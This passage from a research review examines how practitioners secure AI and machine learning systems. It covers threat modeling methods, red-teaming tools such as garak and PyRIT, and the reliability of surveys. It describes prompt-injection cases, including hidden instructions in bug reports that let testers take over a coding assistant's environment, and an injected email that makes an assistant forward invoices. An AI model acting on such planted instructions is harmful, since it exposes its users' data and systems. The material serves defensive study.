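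These developers had a financial reason to act, because they pay for whatever a thief does with their key. Gao and colleagues cite a case where the potential loss exceeded $46,000 a day. But half the vulnerable apps had 16 or fewer user ratings. Many may have been side projects whose developers did not read a message sent through the App Store's contact page, or did not think a thief would bother to steal their key.

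### Which explanation fits which group

| Group | What they knew | What they did | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agent developers (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 of 28 raised prompt injection unprompted | Postponed the work or built safeguards by hand | Lack of knowledge |
| IBM developers (Lee and colleagues) | 10 of 35 raised attacks on connected resources or damage to them | Restricted their agents, at some cost to usefulness | Organizational incentives |
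| Builders of coding agents (Lyu and colleagues) | Some said the danger was common knowledge | Sometimes put performance before safeguards | Organizational incentives |
| iPhone app developers (Gao and colleagues) | Researchers told them about the flaw | Made a clear fix in 27 of 146 serious cases | Knowledge for the original flaw, effort for the slow repair |

The knowledge explanation fits the independent developers best because many did not recognize attacks even after an interviewer described them. Some evidence suggests that training would help. Five participants drew on what they had learned in company jobs, and one had learned to counter prompt injection in an employer's training. But nobody was asking these developers for security either. Eleven said that their products received little or no regulatory checking because they shared the products in chat groups and similar places instead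 of the main app stores. Training alone might not persuade the nine who were waiting for their product to grow before addressing security.

The evidence from IBM and the builders of coding agents suggests that incentives are a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge, but the choice of participants exaggerates the difference. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on risk, so their study cannot show how many other IBM developers lack the knowledge. Even so, nine of their participants said they had little established practice or expertise to learn from. Ren and colleagues found a similar conflict over incentives in generative AI red teaming. One participant mentioned a running joke that the red team and the product director were always on opposing sides.

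Neither explanation accounts for the 13 IBM developers who said that mature controls for agents did not exist yet. Even with good training, enough time and a supportive manager, a developer cannot get a complete defense against prompt injection. Developers often have to choose between a less useful agent and a less safe one, and that choice would remain difficult in a company that took security very seriously.

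The argument that research studies the wrong attacks applies to only part of this work. It is a fair defense of a developer who rents a model and has never heard of model stealing. It also partly supports the IBM developers' concern with accuracy, since errors without an attacker caused far more of the known harm than prompt injection did in the collection of agent incidents described earlier. Hidden text that addresses AI systems is also often innocent. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that its most common use on the code-sharing site GitHub was by projects instructing their own agents. But the argument is no excuse for an open server or an exposed API key, which a thief can exploit without knowing anything about machine learning.

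## Whether better methods and testing tools would change practice

In 2020, most of the organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Researchers and companies have since published threat modeling methods designed for AI systems, as well as free software that attacks models to find their weaknesses. These can save engineers time and reduce how much they have to learn, but they are little help if their employer doesn't want the work done. There is also little evidence about who uses them.

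### Three threat modeling methods on one system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried out new threat modeling methods on the small company's product mentioned earlier, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They searched the research literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods, all published in 2024:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts what needs protecting into data, model, environment and process, then lists threats to each under STRIDE's six categories.
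- ADMIn works through known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI components such as prompts and pre-trained models to the data flow diagram. Its software then suggests threats from catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS.

The researchers did the analysis themselves and kept the company's developers informed. They covered only the parts of the system that use generative AI, which they count as three components in one place but analyze as four processes: reading PDF attachments, handling validated emails, preparing customer records and writing reports. They then compared each method's threats with ten risks for LLM-integrated applications listed by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance.

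| OWASP risk | What it means | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model's answers reveal private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A model or library from outside is unsafe | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data or the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
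| Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's answers without checking them | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task requires | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals its developer's instructions | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | There are flaws in the document index that some models search | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
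| Misinformation | People rely on false answers | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Someone overloads the system or runs up its costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the nine risks that applied, the AI-as-a-Service framework found three and the other two methods found four each. A team that used all three methods would still have found only four.

The AI-as-a-Service framework does not cover prompt injection, which is a serious gap because this system processes mail from outsiders. It covers evasion, membership inference and model stealing, but the company rents its models, so at least model stealing is mainly the provider's problem. This supports the complaint that research concentrates on attacks that matter little to practitioners.

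None of the methods found excessive agency, which largely determines how much harm an injected instruction can do. A team using ADMIn would learn that all four processes are open to prompt injection, but the method would not lead it to check whether any of them has more permissions than it needs.

The table may overstate how well the methods cover poisoning, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count feeding manipulated data to a working model as poisoning, whereas the term usually means altering training data. It may understate coverage of other categories, since they left a category blank when the match was unclear and judged methods from 2024 against a 2025 list. They also did not try ordinary STRIDE on the same system, so the study cannot show whether the new methods find more than STRIDE does.

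Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods without having used them. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven questions, including the effort it would take. They also rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for finding important threats and for revealing threats they would otherwise have missed, even though only ADMIn found prompt injection. Developers may therefore prefer a method that misses the most important threat. The researchers suggest that the framework was rated higher partly because its descriptions were more detailed, and partly because ADMIn's section on attacks on models seemed irrelevant to a company that doesn't build any.

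The team did learn something, and one member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The group named prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks among the most valuable findings. This supports the view that practitioners lack knowledge, although the team might have learned the same thing from reading OWASP's list.

Participants said that before adopting a method they would want templates or checklists, short training sessions, a link to their ticketing system, and clear ownership. Templates and training address a lack of knowledge. A ticket puts a threat on the same list as the team's other tasks, but somebody still has to prioritize it and, whatever the method, decide who owns it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues do not report whether the company adopted any of the methods.

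### What the testing tools do

Threat modeling examines a design, whereas a security testing tool attacks the finished model or application. The table describes four well-known open-source tools.

| Tool | Maker and date | What it attacks | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM, 2018 | Mainly models that classify images, text or other data | Writes Python code that loads a model and runs attacks or defenses |
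| Counterfit | Microsoft, 2021 | The same kinds of model | Types commands that run attacks from ART and a similar library, TextAttack |
| garak | NVIDIA, 2024 | Language models and chat systems | Chooses a set of ready-made tests and runs them |
| PyRIT | Microsoft, 2024 | Models that generate text, images or audio | Writes Python code that combines ready-made parts into an attack |

A lack of tools cannot fully explain the answers from 2020, because ART already existed. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a library for researchers and developers that works with TensorFlow and PyTorch, and 16 of the 28 organizations built models with toolkits like these. The organizations may not have heard of ART, or it may not have suited their security staff. Microsoft designed Counterfit for security professionals, with commands similar to those of the attack software they already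 used.

To run a test with garak, the user names a target, which can be a model or a whole application that takes and returns text, and picks some "probes", each of which looks for one kind of weakness. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) lists probes for prompt injection, for getting a model to repeat its training data, and for instructions hidden in an encoding such as Base64. The tool can send the target thousands of prompts, and can reword or encode them first. "Detectors" then check each answer by searching for telltale phrases or using another model to classify it. At the end, garak produces a complete log, a list of the prompts that succeeded and a summary with the most successful probes first.

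PyRIT can also adapt its attack to the target's answers. One language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a scorer judges whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the first model uses the conversation so far to write another prompt. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) tested this on Gandalf, a practice chatbot that guards a password on each of ten increasingly difficult levels. They report in *PyRIT* that the tool extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4.

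Automation is especially useful because a language model may respond differently each time to the same prompt. If an injection works 2% of the time, someone who tries it 50 times by hand has a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.98⁵⁰). A tool that tries it 500 times has less than a 0.01% chance of missing it.

But a tool tests only for the threats it was built or configured to detect. Suppose a team wants to know whether the email assistant described earlier will forward a customer's invoices if a stranger tells it to. The evidence would be in the outgoing mail, so a detector that reads only the assistant's answer could miss it. PyRIT's design allows an attack to arrive by email and lets users write their own scorers, so the team could build the right test, but it would first have to identify the threat.

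CSET's *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, a review of 23 tools by a research center at Georgetown University, found that teams without coding skills are largely limited to the threats a tool's makers had in mind. Of the tools that could test a system directly, more than half used an AI model to score the answers, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable those scores were. Even skilled users face a lot of setup work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that PyRIT's users have to know which attacks suit a target and how to configure and combine its parts. This difficulty helps the paper's case for an agent that takes instructions in plain language, but CSET's review also supports the point.

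### Evidence that companies use the tools

There appears to be no public, independent count of how many companies use these tools, and most of the available claims come from companies that make or sell testing tools.

Microsoft is the best-documented user of PyRIT. By October 2024, its red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, according to Lopez Munoz and colleagues. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits the tool with moving the team from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation. This shows that PyRIT is useful to specialists who helped write it and can change whatever doesn't suit them, advantages that an ordinary product team lacks.

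Claims about other companies are vaguer. Microsoft had several outside organizations try Counterfit on their own models before its release in May 2021. That December, Microsoft said organizations of all sizes had "heavily downloaded and explored" the tool, but an organization can explore a tool without running it before every release. Mindgard's *41 Best AI Red Teaming Tools* (2026) reports that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500 use Promptfoo, another open-source tool. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits if demand looks strong. Even if the figure is right, it could include companies where only one team tested one chatbot.

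Interviews suggest that testing tools were little used outside specialist teams. Only one of the 21 practitioners in the study by Mink and colleagues (2023) had tested a model for these weaknesses before release, so at most one could have used a tool to do so. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues wrote that no single tool for testing language models was widely used. They cited 2023 interviews with people who attacked language models and had learned about methods mainly from online communities, especially on Twitter and Discord. This evidence is thin, and most of it predates garak and PyRIT, so use may have risen since.

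Stars on GitHub, the site where developers share most of this software, are weak evidence of how many people use a tool, though they are often cited when better data is missing. Lopez Munoz and colleagues, for example, mention PyRIT's 1,500 stars as a sign of an active community. A star is a bookmark, which people can add without ever running the software, and engineers who test models every week may not bother to add one. Stars also accumulate, because few people remove them when they lose interest.

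Download counts are also misleading, because many companies rebuild and test their software automatically, and each build may download every library again. A team that runs 20 such builds a day, 250 days a year, makes 5,000 downloads of the same tool. Another company might download the tool once, keep a copy on its own servers and use it in a hundred projects.

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined the GitHub records of 28 tools, including ART and Counterfit but not garak or PyRIT. CleverHans, a library for making adversarial examples, had the most stars (6,402), but its developers had not changed its main code in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that stars are not direct evidence of adoption, but they call CleverHans "widely adopted" when discussing its stars.

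The records are better evidence of whether anyone maintains the tools. By the 180-day rule, 5 of the 28 were active, 22 were inactive and the owners had archived one. Counterfit, which Microsoft had promoted as an answer to the lack of tools in 2020, was among the inactive ones. An inactive tool may still work, but attacks and the libraries it depends on keep changing. In 2024, Lopez Munoz and colleagues noted that Counterfit did not support attacks on generative models. A company that had trained its staff to use Counterfit would have needed a different tool to test a chatbot.

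The older tools also focus on evasion, which accounts for 89.1% of the attacks that the 28 tools support. Only three of the tools are mainly for large language models. A developer who searches for a well-known tool could easily choose one that is out of date or tests for the wrong threat.

### A shared hub of resources

In July 2026, a group of experts proposed addressing this problem with a free, curated collection of AI security tools, guidance and training materials. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked this collection the most cost-effective of 68 possible projects. Each entry would state what a tool is and isn't good for and when it was last reviewed. The collection would also have a "Start here" section for software developers who are not security experts.

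The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. At a workshop, 14 experts rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Seven other experts estimated the effort required, and the researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

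The hub scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, although the experts gave it an average importance of only 8.75, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI had the highest importance, at 46.89, but a cost-effectiveness of 0.18. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which was about 4 for the hub and 260 for the strategy. The hub came first despite its low importance because it would be easy to build and had little competition.

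A single vote may also have decided the result. The hub's scores had a standard deviation of 27.8, which is possible only if at least one expert rated it 5, because all lower ratings convert to scores between −10 and 10. If one expert had rated it 4 instead of 5, its average importance would have fallen by at least 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14), to 2.3 or less. Its cost-effectiveness would then have been at most about 0.6, ranking it sixth or lower. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may amplify extreme ratings.

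The idea the experts rated also differed slightly from the detailed proposals, which individual authors wrote separately. The workshop's description mentioned materials on defending against nation-states but not a section for ordinary developers. As evidence that a hub is needed, the paper cites the World Economic Forum's 2025 report on how many organizations assess AI tools, but the 2026 report gave a much higher figure.

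Four of the 12 authors disclosed commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security assessments to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff also helped design the study. The fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The second and third highest cost-effectiveness scores went to protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for red teaming, both of which could bring Irregular more business. RAND, the research organization that helped run the study, gave its independent reviewers the disclosure and asked them to check for bias. The hub would be free, and the disclosure does not list it among the recommendations that could benefit either company, so these interests give less reason to doubt its score than the scores of the two projects ranked just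 below it.

A hub would probably help people who are already looking for a tool, such as the independent developers who built their own safeguards, but it would do much less for teams that don't look for one because nobody has asked them to test anything.

### Components that are secure by default

Another approach is to require less security knowledge from developers. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue that typical developers and users no longer have the expertise to secure AI agents. They want researchers to supply "plug-and-play" security tools. Their main example is a sandbox that a developer could add with a simple command to isolate an agent's code from the rest of the system.

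They base the argument on two penetration tests of proprietary agent products that their team at IBM carried out in 2025. The first product was an assistant that read a bug report when a developer tagged it, searched the code and proposed a fix. The testers found that anyone allowed to post a report could include instructions that were invisible on the web page but that the assistant still read. The assistant could run only commands from an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs. Together, these flaws let the testers take control of the environment where the assistant ran, which gave them access to stored copies of other projects' code.

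The product's developers had thought about security. They treated a user's decision to tag a report as consent to whatever the assistant did next, but the user could not see the hidden text. They also relied on the list of commands and on a cloud platform that had already hosted ordinary software. The platform's monitoring did not flag the attack because the actions came from a trusted internal service. These defenses would have been more reasonable for a program with predetermined actions.

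The second product let customers build agents that could run Python code on the provider's systems. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. But the environment where the code ran was poorly isolated, kept data between sessions and contained files that could have helped an intruder extend an attack. Customers could not have fixed these problems because they were in the provider's platform.

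A good ready-made sandbox would have limited the damage in both cases, even if the developers had never heard of prompt injection, and would have taken less effort than building their own. The study of iPhone apps offers some indirect support for this argument. After researchers warned them, few developers added a login check to a server that anyone could use. If the server software had come with the check already switched on, they would not have needed to add it.

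Two tests are too few to show how common such flaws are, and Eykholt and colleagues did not test whether developers would adopt ready-made components. Their review of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, suggests that supplying the components is not enough. As of February 2026, OpenClaw included a sandbox, but by default its main session ran outside it, typically with all the user's privileges. Users could restrict what OpenClaw did at several levels, but the rules for which setting took priority were complicated. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may misconfigure or weaken such settings. A protective component therefore has to be on by default and easy to adjust, or people may switch it off the first time it blocks something they want to do.

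Even a well-designed default cannot determine what a particular product should be allowed to do. A sandbox around the email assistant could block every connection except the one to the mail server, but an injected instruction could still make the assistant forward invoices, because sending mail is part of its job. Preventing that still takes threat modeling. Eykholt and colleagues began their first test by working out who could attack the assistant they were testing, and noted that people with no right to change a project's code could still post a bug report for the assistant to read.

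## How far interview and survey results can be trusted

Most of the evidence about practitioners comes from what they told researchers about their own work. Researchers rarely chose participants at random, though the British breaches survey is one exception. The resulting errors can make a problem look larger or smaller than it is, but some strengthen a finding. For example, if people recruited through security groups know little about attacks, practitioners in general probably know even less.

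### Who takes part

Bieringer and colleagues asked two large multinationals for interviews, but both refused after internal risk assessments. The researchers therefore turned to companies with fewer than 200 employees, where they could persuade decision-makers directly. Companies that assess the risk of an interview probably also assess the risk of their software, so leaving them out probably makes practitioners look less prepared than they are. However, a company might also refuse because it knows its defenses are poor.

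Refusals may also lead surveys to undercount attacks, since people who have dealt with a real attack are probably the most likely to be bound to silence. One person declined to take part in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* for reasons of confidentiality. Surveys are more likely to overcount knowledge. Of the study's 139 participants, 40 (29%) said they knew about adversarial machine learning, but nine other people declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant. If those nine had answered and none had claimed such knowledge, the share would have fallen only to 27%, but nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation.

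Researchers often know little about the people who decline to take part. Gekker and colleagues invited 30 experts to their first interviews and spoke to five, though they did not intend these interviews to be representative. Verreydt and colleagues had no information about anyone who had turned down the Dutch cybersecurity center that supplied their contacts.

A study of a single employer describes only one company in the industry, however many people take part. All 35 developers in the IBM study had access to the same ethics board and tools, so the results probably make developers in general look better supported than they are. Single-employer studies are common. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) lists seven studies of AI tools in security operations centers, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks, and three of the seven covered only one organization.

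Studies of several employers can have a milder version of this problem. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people from only 11 companies. All three healthcare participants worked for the same employer, and two of them confused attacks on models with break-ins and access keys. Their similar mistakes may reflect that company's habits.

Recruiting through security communities probably makes practitioners seem more knowledgeable and concerned about security than they are. Kakkad and colleagues recruited 12 people, partly at a cybersecurity conference, and nine of them had worked in security. Mink and colleagues avoided this bias by not mentioning security in their job offer, which is one reason to trust their finding that almost none of their participants had defended a model.

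### What people say about themselves

People like to appear responsible, so they tend to overstate their security work. The security chiefs who answered the World Economic Forum's survey were often reporting on a process they ran themselves, so the 64% figure for organizations with such a process is probably too high. Unflattering answers are more believable, so the true share of developers who often approve a coding agent's actions without close review is unlikely to be much lower than the 64% who say they do.

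Verreydt and colleagues could partly check what participants told them, because some participants showed them reports from real threat modeling sessions, though they may have chosen their better reports. Participants also described many failures, which people trying to impress would probably have left out.

Interviewees can be honest and still be wrong about their own organization. Verreydt and colleagues often interviewed one person at an organization with thousands of employees, and that person may not have known about every team's threat modeling. If so, the results would make threat modeling look rarer than it is. Interviewing both a developer and a security specialist at each organization, as Siva Kumar and colleagues did, reduces this error but does not remove it.

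### How a list of attacks changes the answers

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, participants named their most pressing security challenges before they read any descriptions of attacks, and the two steps gave very different results.

| Attack | Times participants named it without a prompt | Replies explaining a high rating after a description |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 7 | 69 |
| Evasion | 3 | 54 |
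| Model stealing | 1 | 45 |

Answers to the open question probably understate participants' concern, because the researchers asked for the most pressing challenges. Someone worried about passwords, data leaks and model stealing might mention only the first two. Responses to the threat descriptions probably overstate concern, because people tend to find a danger plausible once someone has described it. Some participants reacted this way to the threat the researchers had invented.

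A survey that uses only a list of attacks cannot show which ones practitioners would think of by themselves. This matters because teams doing threat modeling often have to come up with the threats without help. A list also limits the answers to what its makers included. The list of 11 attacks that Siva Kumar and colleagues used in 2020 did not include prompt injection, so nobody could choose it.

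### How precise is 22 out of 25?

Siva Kumar and colleagues reported that 22 of 25 organizations, or 88%, lacked the right tools to secure their models. If the 25 had been a random sample, the luck of the draw could still have made this figure too high or too low. A Wilson interval estimates how far off it might be:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.88), n is the number of organizations (25), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.829 ± 0.129, or about 70% to 96%. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give an impossible upper limit of 101%.

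But the sample was not random, and the interval does not account for how the organizations came to take part. If organizations with the right tools were only a third as likely to take part as those without them, each of the 3 in the sample should count as three, and the corrected share without the right tools would be 22 out of 31, or 71%. If organizations with the right tools were instead three times as likely to take part, perhaps because they were proud of their work, the 3 together should count as one, and the share would be 22 out of 23, or 96%.

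A threefold difference in willingness to take part could therefore shift the result across almost the whole interval. Interviewing 1,000 organizations in the same way would narrow the interval but not reduce this error. Because the sample favored mature organizations, the true share in 2020 was probably above 88%, but nobody can calculate by how much.

### Six tests on 12 people

Kakkad and colleagues tested whether six aspects of people's backgrounds were linked to their concern about attacks, and counted a p-value below 0.05 as a link. If no link exists, each test still has up to a 5% chance of finding one, so six independent tests have up to a 26% chance of finding at least one false link (1 − 0.95⁶).

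A Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which for six tests lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.008. Three reported p-values were below 0.05: 0.017 for work experience in security, 0.035 for education in security and 0.001 for education in privacy. Only the last is below 0.008, and it is the miscalculated value mentioned earlier.

The correction for multiple tests works only if readers know how many tests there were. The paper's appendix contains a seventh test, missing from the main results table, that compares security experience with views on how security measures affect a model. Its reported p-value is 0.007. Counting this test lowers the significance threshold to 0.0071. The researchers' formula gives 0.0076, so the test narrowly fails, and a correctly calculated Fisher's exact test gives about 0.21.

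### What interviews can establish without percentages

Verreydt and colleagues gave few numbers, because precise figures from 13 people "would give a false impression of accuracy". One participant's account of a product owner who was not interested in the results still shows that a team can find threats and then do nothing about them. Interviews can also reveal the different reasons this happens, but not how often it happens.

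The same caution applies to counts. In the IBM study, 8 of 35 developers raised the risk that an agent would break its own rules. This is best read as the minimum number of the 35 who worried about it, because a semi-structured interview takes a different course with each person, and someone who does not mention a risk may still worry about it. If only half of those who had this worry mentioned it, 16 of the 35 had it. The 23% share also may not apply to developers in general, because all 35 worked for one company and had worked on risk.

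Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point where further interviews add no new themes. Bieringer and colleagues heard no new topics after eight interviews and stopped at 15. Lyu and colleagues judged that they were close to saturation after 18 interviews, did two more that added nothing major, and stopped. Verreydt and colleagues stopped because they ran out of contacts, although their later interviews had also added nothing major.

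Saturation suggests that the researchers have found the common themes, but they may have missed rarer ones. If one practitioner in ten would mention a problem, the chance that nobody mentions it is 21% in 15 interviews (0.9¹⁵) and 12% in 20 interviews. Saturation also applies only to the kind of people interviewed. Another 15 interviews at start-ups would not have shown what the two multinationals were doing.

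Agreement between coders measures how consistently they interpreted participants' answers. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the two coders agreed less about why participants dismissed an attack than about why participants considered it relevant. For poisoning, Cohen's kappa was 0.65 for reasons for dismissing the attack and 0.79 for reasons for considering it relevant, and the other three attacks showed the same pattern. The counts of reasons for dismissing attacks are therefore somewhat less reliable, although the researchers counted only the labels on which both coders agreed.

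Two coders can also misunderstand a participant in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reduced this risk by asking participants whether the interpretations were accurate. Such a check can correct a researcher's mistake, but it will not reveal something a participant chose to hide.

### Vendors' surveys

Companies that sell security products publish many of the surveys in this field, and they benefit if attacks look common or their products look popular. A survey can also mislead even if every answer is honest. IBM's 2026 figure for AI breaches, for example, covers only organizations that had suffered a breach of some kind.

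Siva Kumar and colleagues, who conducted the 2020 interviews, also worked for a company, Microsoft, which sells security products and machine learning services. Organizations that hope for help from a large supplier may stress what they lack, and the 22 organizations said they were looking for guidance. This would raise the 88% figure, countering the downward effect of choosing mature organizations.

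Bieringer and colleagues point out that corporate research groups carry out many of the studies of practitioners because companies are wary of outsiders. Ignoring their studies would mean losing evidence that is hard to get any other way. Outside funding can leave researchers fairly independent. The Dutch cybersecurity center paid for the study by Verreydt and colleagues and helped choose its questions, but the researchers did the rest of the work themselves and published their interview guide and list of codes. A vendor's survey deserves more trust if it includes the exact questions, how the company found its respondents and how many people answered each question.

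### Old data and changing terms

Bieringer and colleagues warned that their findings "can only be valid temporarily", and some early results soon became outdated. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, based on work done two or three years after the 2020 interviews, could not confirm the earlier view of attacks on models as "futuristic". Studies from before 2023 probably understate how many practitioners now know that a model can be attacked, and they contain almost nothing about prompt injection.

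The meaning of survey terms has also changed. The questionnaire for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* used "artificial intelligence" throughout, even though the researchers were studying machine learning. Around 2022, many participants would have taken the term to mean a model their own team had trained. Today the same question might make them think of a vendor's chatbot, so a change in the answers could reflect a change in what people call AI.

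Several Dutch participants described security practices that closely resembled threat modeling, but their organizations did not call them that. Other organizations may call it a security design review or a risk assessment. Asking about threat modeling by name misses this work, but asking about "security practices" also counts measures such as firewalls. A better question would describe the activity, for example by asking whether anyone drew the system and listed ways to attack it before the last release.

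### Could language models replace respondents?

Because practitioners are hard to recruit, some researchers have asked language models to answer surveys instead. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested this with surveys about security operations centers.

Six security professionals first answered a questionnaire about the use of AI in their work. Six models then answered it while playing people with the same roles, industries and experience, and each model did this ten times. The models' answers had little in common with the professionals', and for most models the similarity score was zero. The professionals also disagreed widely with one another, which weakens this evidence, because a seventh professional might have matched them poorly too.

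The next test was a fairer test of the models, because they only had to predict how the answers of 20 practitioners in an earlier study were divided among the options. Each model gave nearly the same prediction every time. The predictions looked close to the real results on a measure of overall shape, but most models did badly on a measure that heavily penalizes errors in rare answers, because they overestimated how common these answers were. This is a serious flaw for studying machine learning security, where the rare answer is often the important one, such as that of the 3 organizations in 25 that secured their models.

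The last test was whether the models could reproduce annual surveys from 2017 to 2025 (there was none for 2020). Their answers matched the real ones poorly in every year and hardly followed the changes from year to year. A researcher who used them to find out whether practice had improved since 2020 would probably have concluded that little had changed.

Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that language models can help researchers try out a questionnaire but cannot replace experts. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may do better. They also prompted each model to play the whole group at once, which may have made the answers more alike.

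Studies in other fields suggest that language models can partly reproduce people's survey answers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was given the backgrounds of real participants in a US election study, and its answers correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites later work in which models misrepresented the differences within and between groups and changed their answers depending on the order and labeling of the options. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of disaster preparedness, the best models came within about one point of real people's answers on a five-point scale. That is accurate enough to show whether a question will produce varied answers, but an error of one point could turn "low risk" into "medium risk".

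The main obstacle is that few companies publish what they do before a release, whereas voting has been polled for decades. Better models would not change this. A model can predict what a typical security manager would say, but it cannot report from inside a company whether anyone examined the design of a particular product.

Language models may already be affecting survey results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments on detecting and discouraging respondents' use of language models to write their answers. Respondents did this significantly more often on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In a survey about attacks on models, this would probably make practitioners look better informed than they are, since a chatbot can explain membership inference to someone who has never heard of it. The surveys from 2020 and early 2022 have the advantage of predating ChatGPT.

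### Studies that would give better answers

The World Economic Forum's two surveys had different respondents, so they cannot show which organizations began assessing AI tools or whether any stopped. A repeated panel, which would ask the same organizations the same questions every year, could show this. It could also show whether organizations add defenses after an attack or notice attacks because they already have defenses, a question that *Machine Learning Security in Industry* left open. The least interested organizations would probably drop out first, making the panel look increasingly careful, so researchers would have to keep recruiting new organizations at random.

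Audits of threat modeling documents would rely less on what people say. Researchers could choose recent releases at random and ask for the diagram, the list of threats and the decision about each threat. For the email assistant described earlier, they would check whether the diagram shows strangers' messages reaching the model, whether anyone listed prompt injection, and whether the restriction the team chose is in the finished product. One of the Dutch participants suggested also checking whether a penetration test finds problems the threat model missed.

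Audits of documents would miss some real work, because some teams write little down and the Dutch participants valued the discussion more than the report. Companies would also hesitate to show outsiders a list of their weaknesses, so their own staff might have to score the documents using the researchers' criteria, with an outsider checking a few.

Researchers can also watch people work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed developers about security and then recorded them doing a programming task with an AI assistant, including any security decisions they made or overlooked. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared how secure 44 developers thought their code was with the flaws it contained. The same could be done with threat models, although people who know someone is watching may take more care than usual.

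Only a trial can show what would change practice. Verreydt and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary software development that come close to one. Stevens and colleagues introduced a threat modeling method at New York City Cyber Command and followed its adoption. Weir and colleagues ran security sessions and assessed whether developers could then produce threat assessments and whether product managers became more involved.

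A trial could separate lack of knowledge from lack of incentive by randomly assigning machine learning teams to four groups. One group would get training in attacks on models, another would get paid time for threat modeling and credit for it in performance reviews, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. Researchers would assign whole teams because colleagues share what they learn. A year later, they would audit each team's documents and product.

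Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of teams would normally produce an adequate threat model and training raised this to 40%, researchers would need about 80 teams with training and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use the same 160 teams to test the effect of paid time and credit, provided that neither this measure nor training greatly changes the effect of the other. Few companies have that many teams building machine learning products, so several would have to take part, including some like those that refused to be interviewed.
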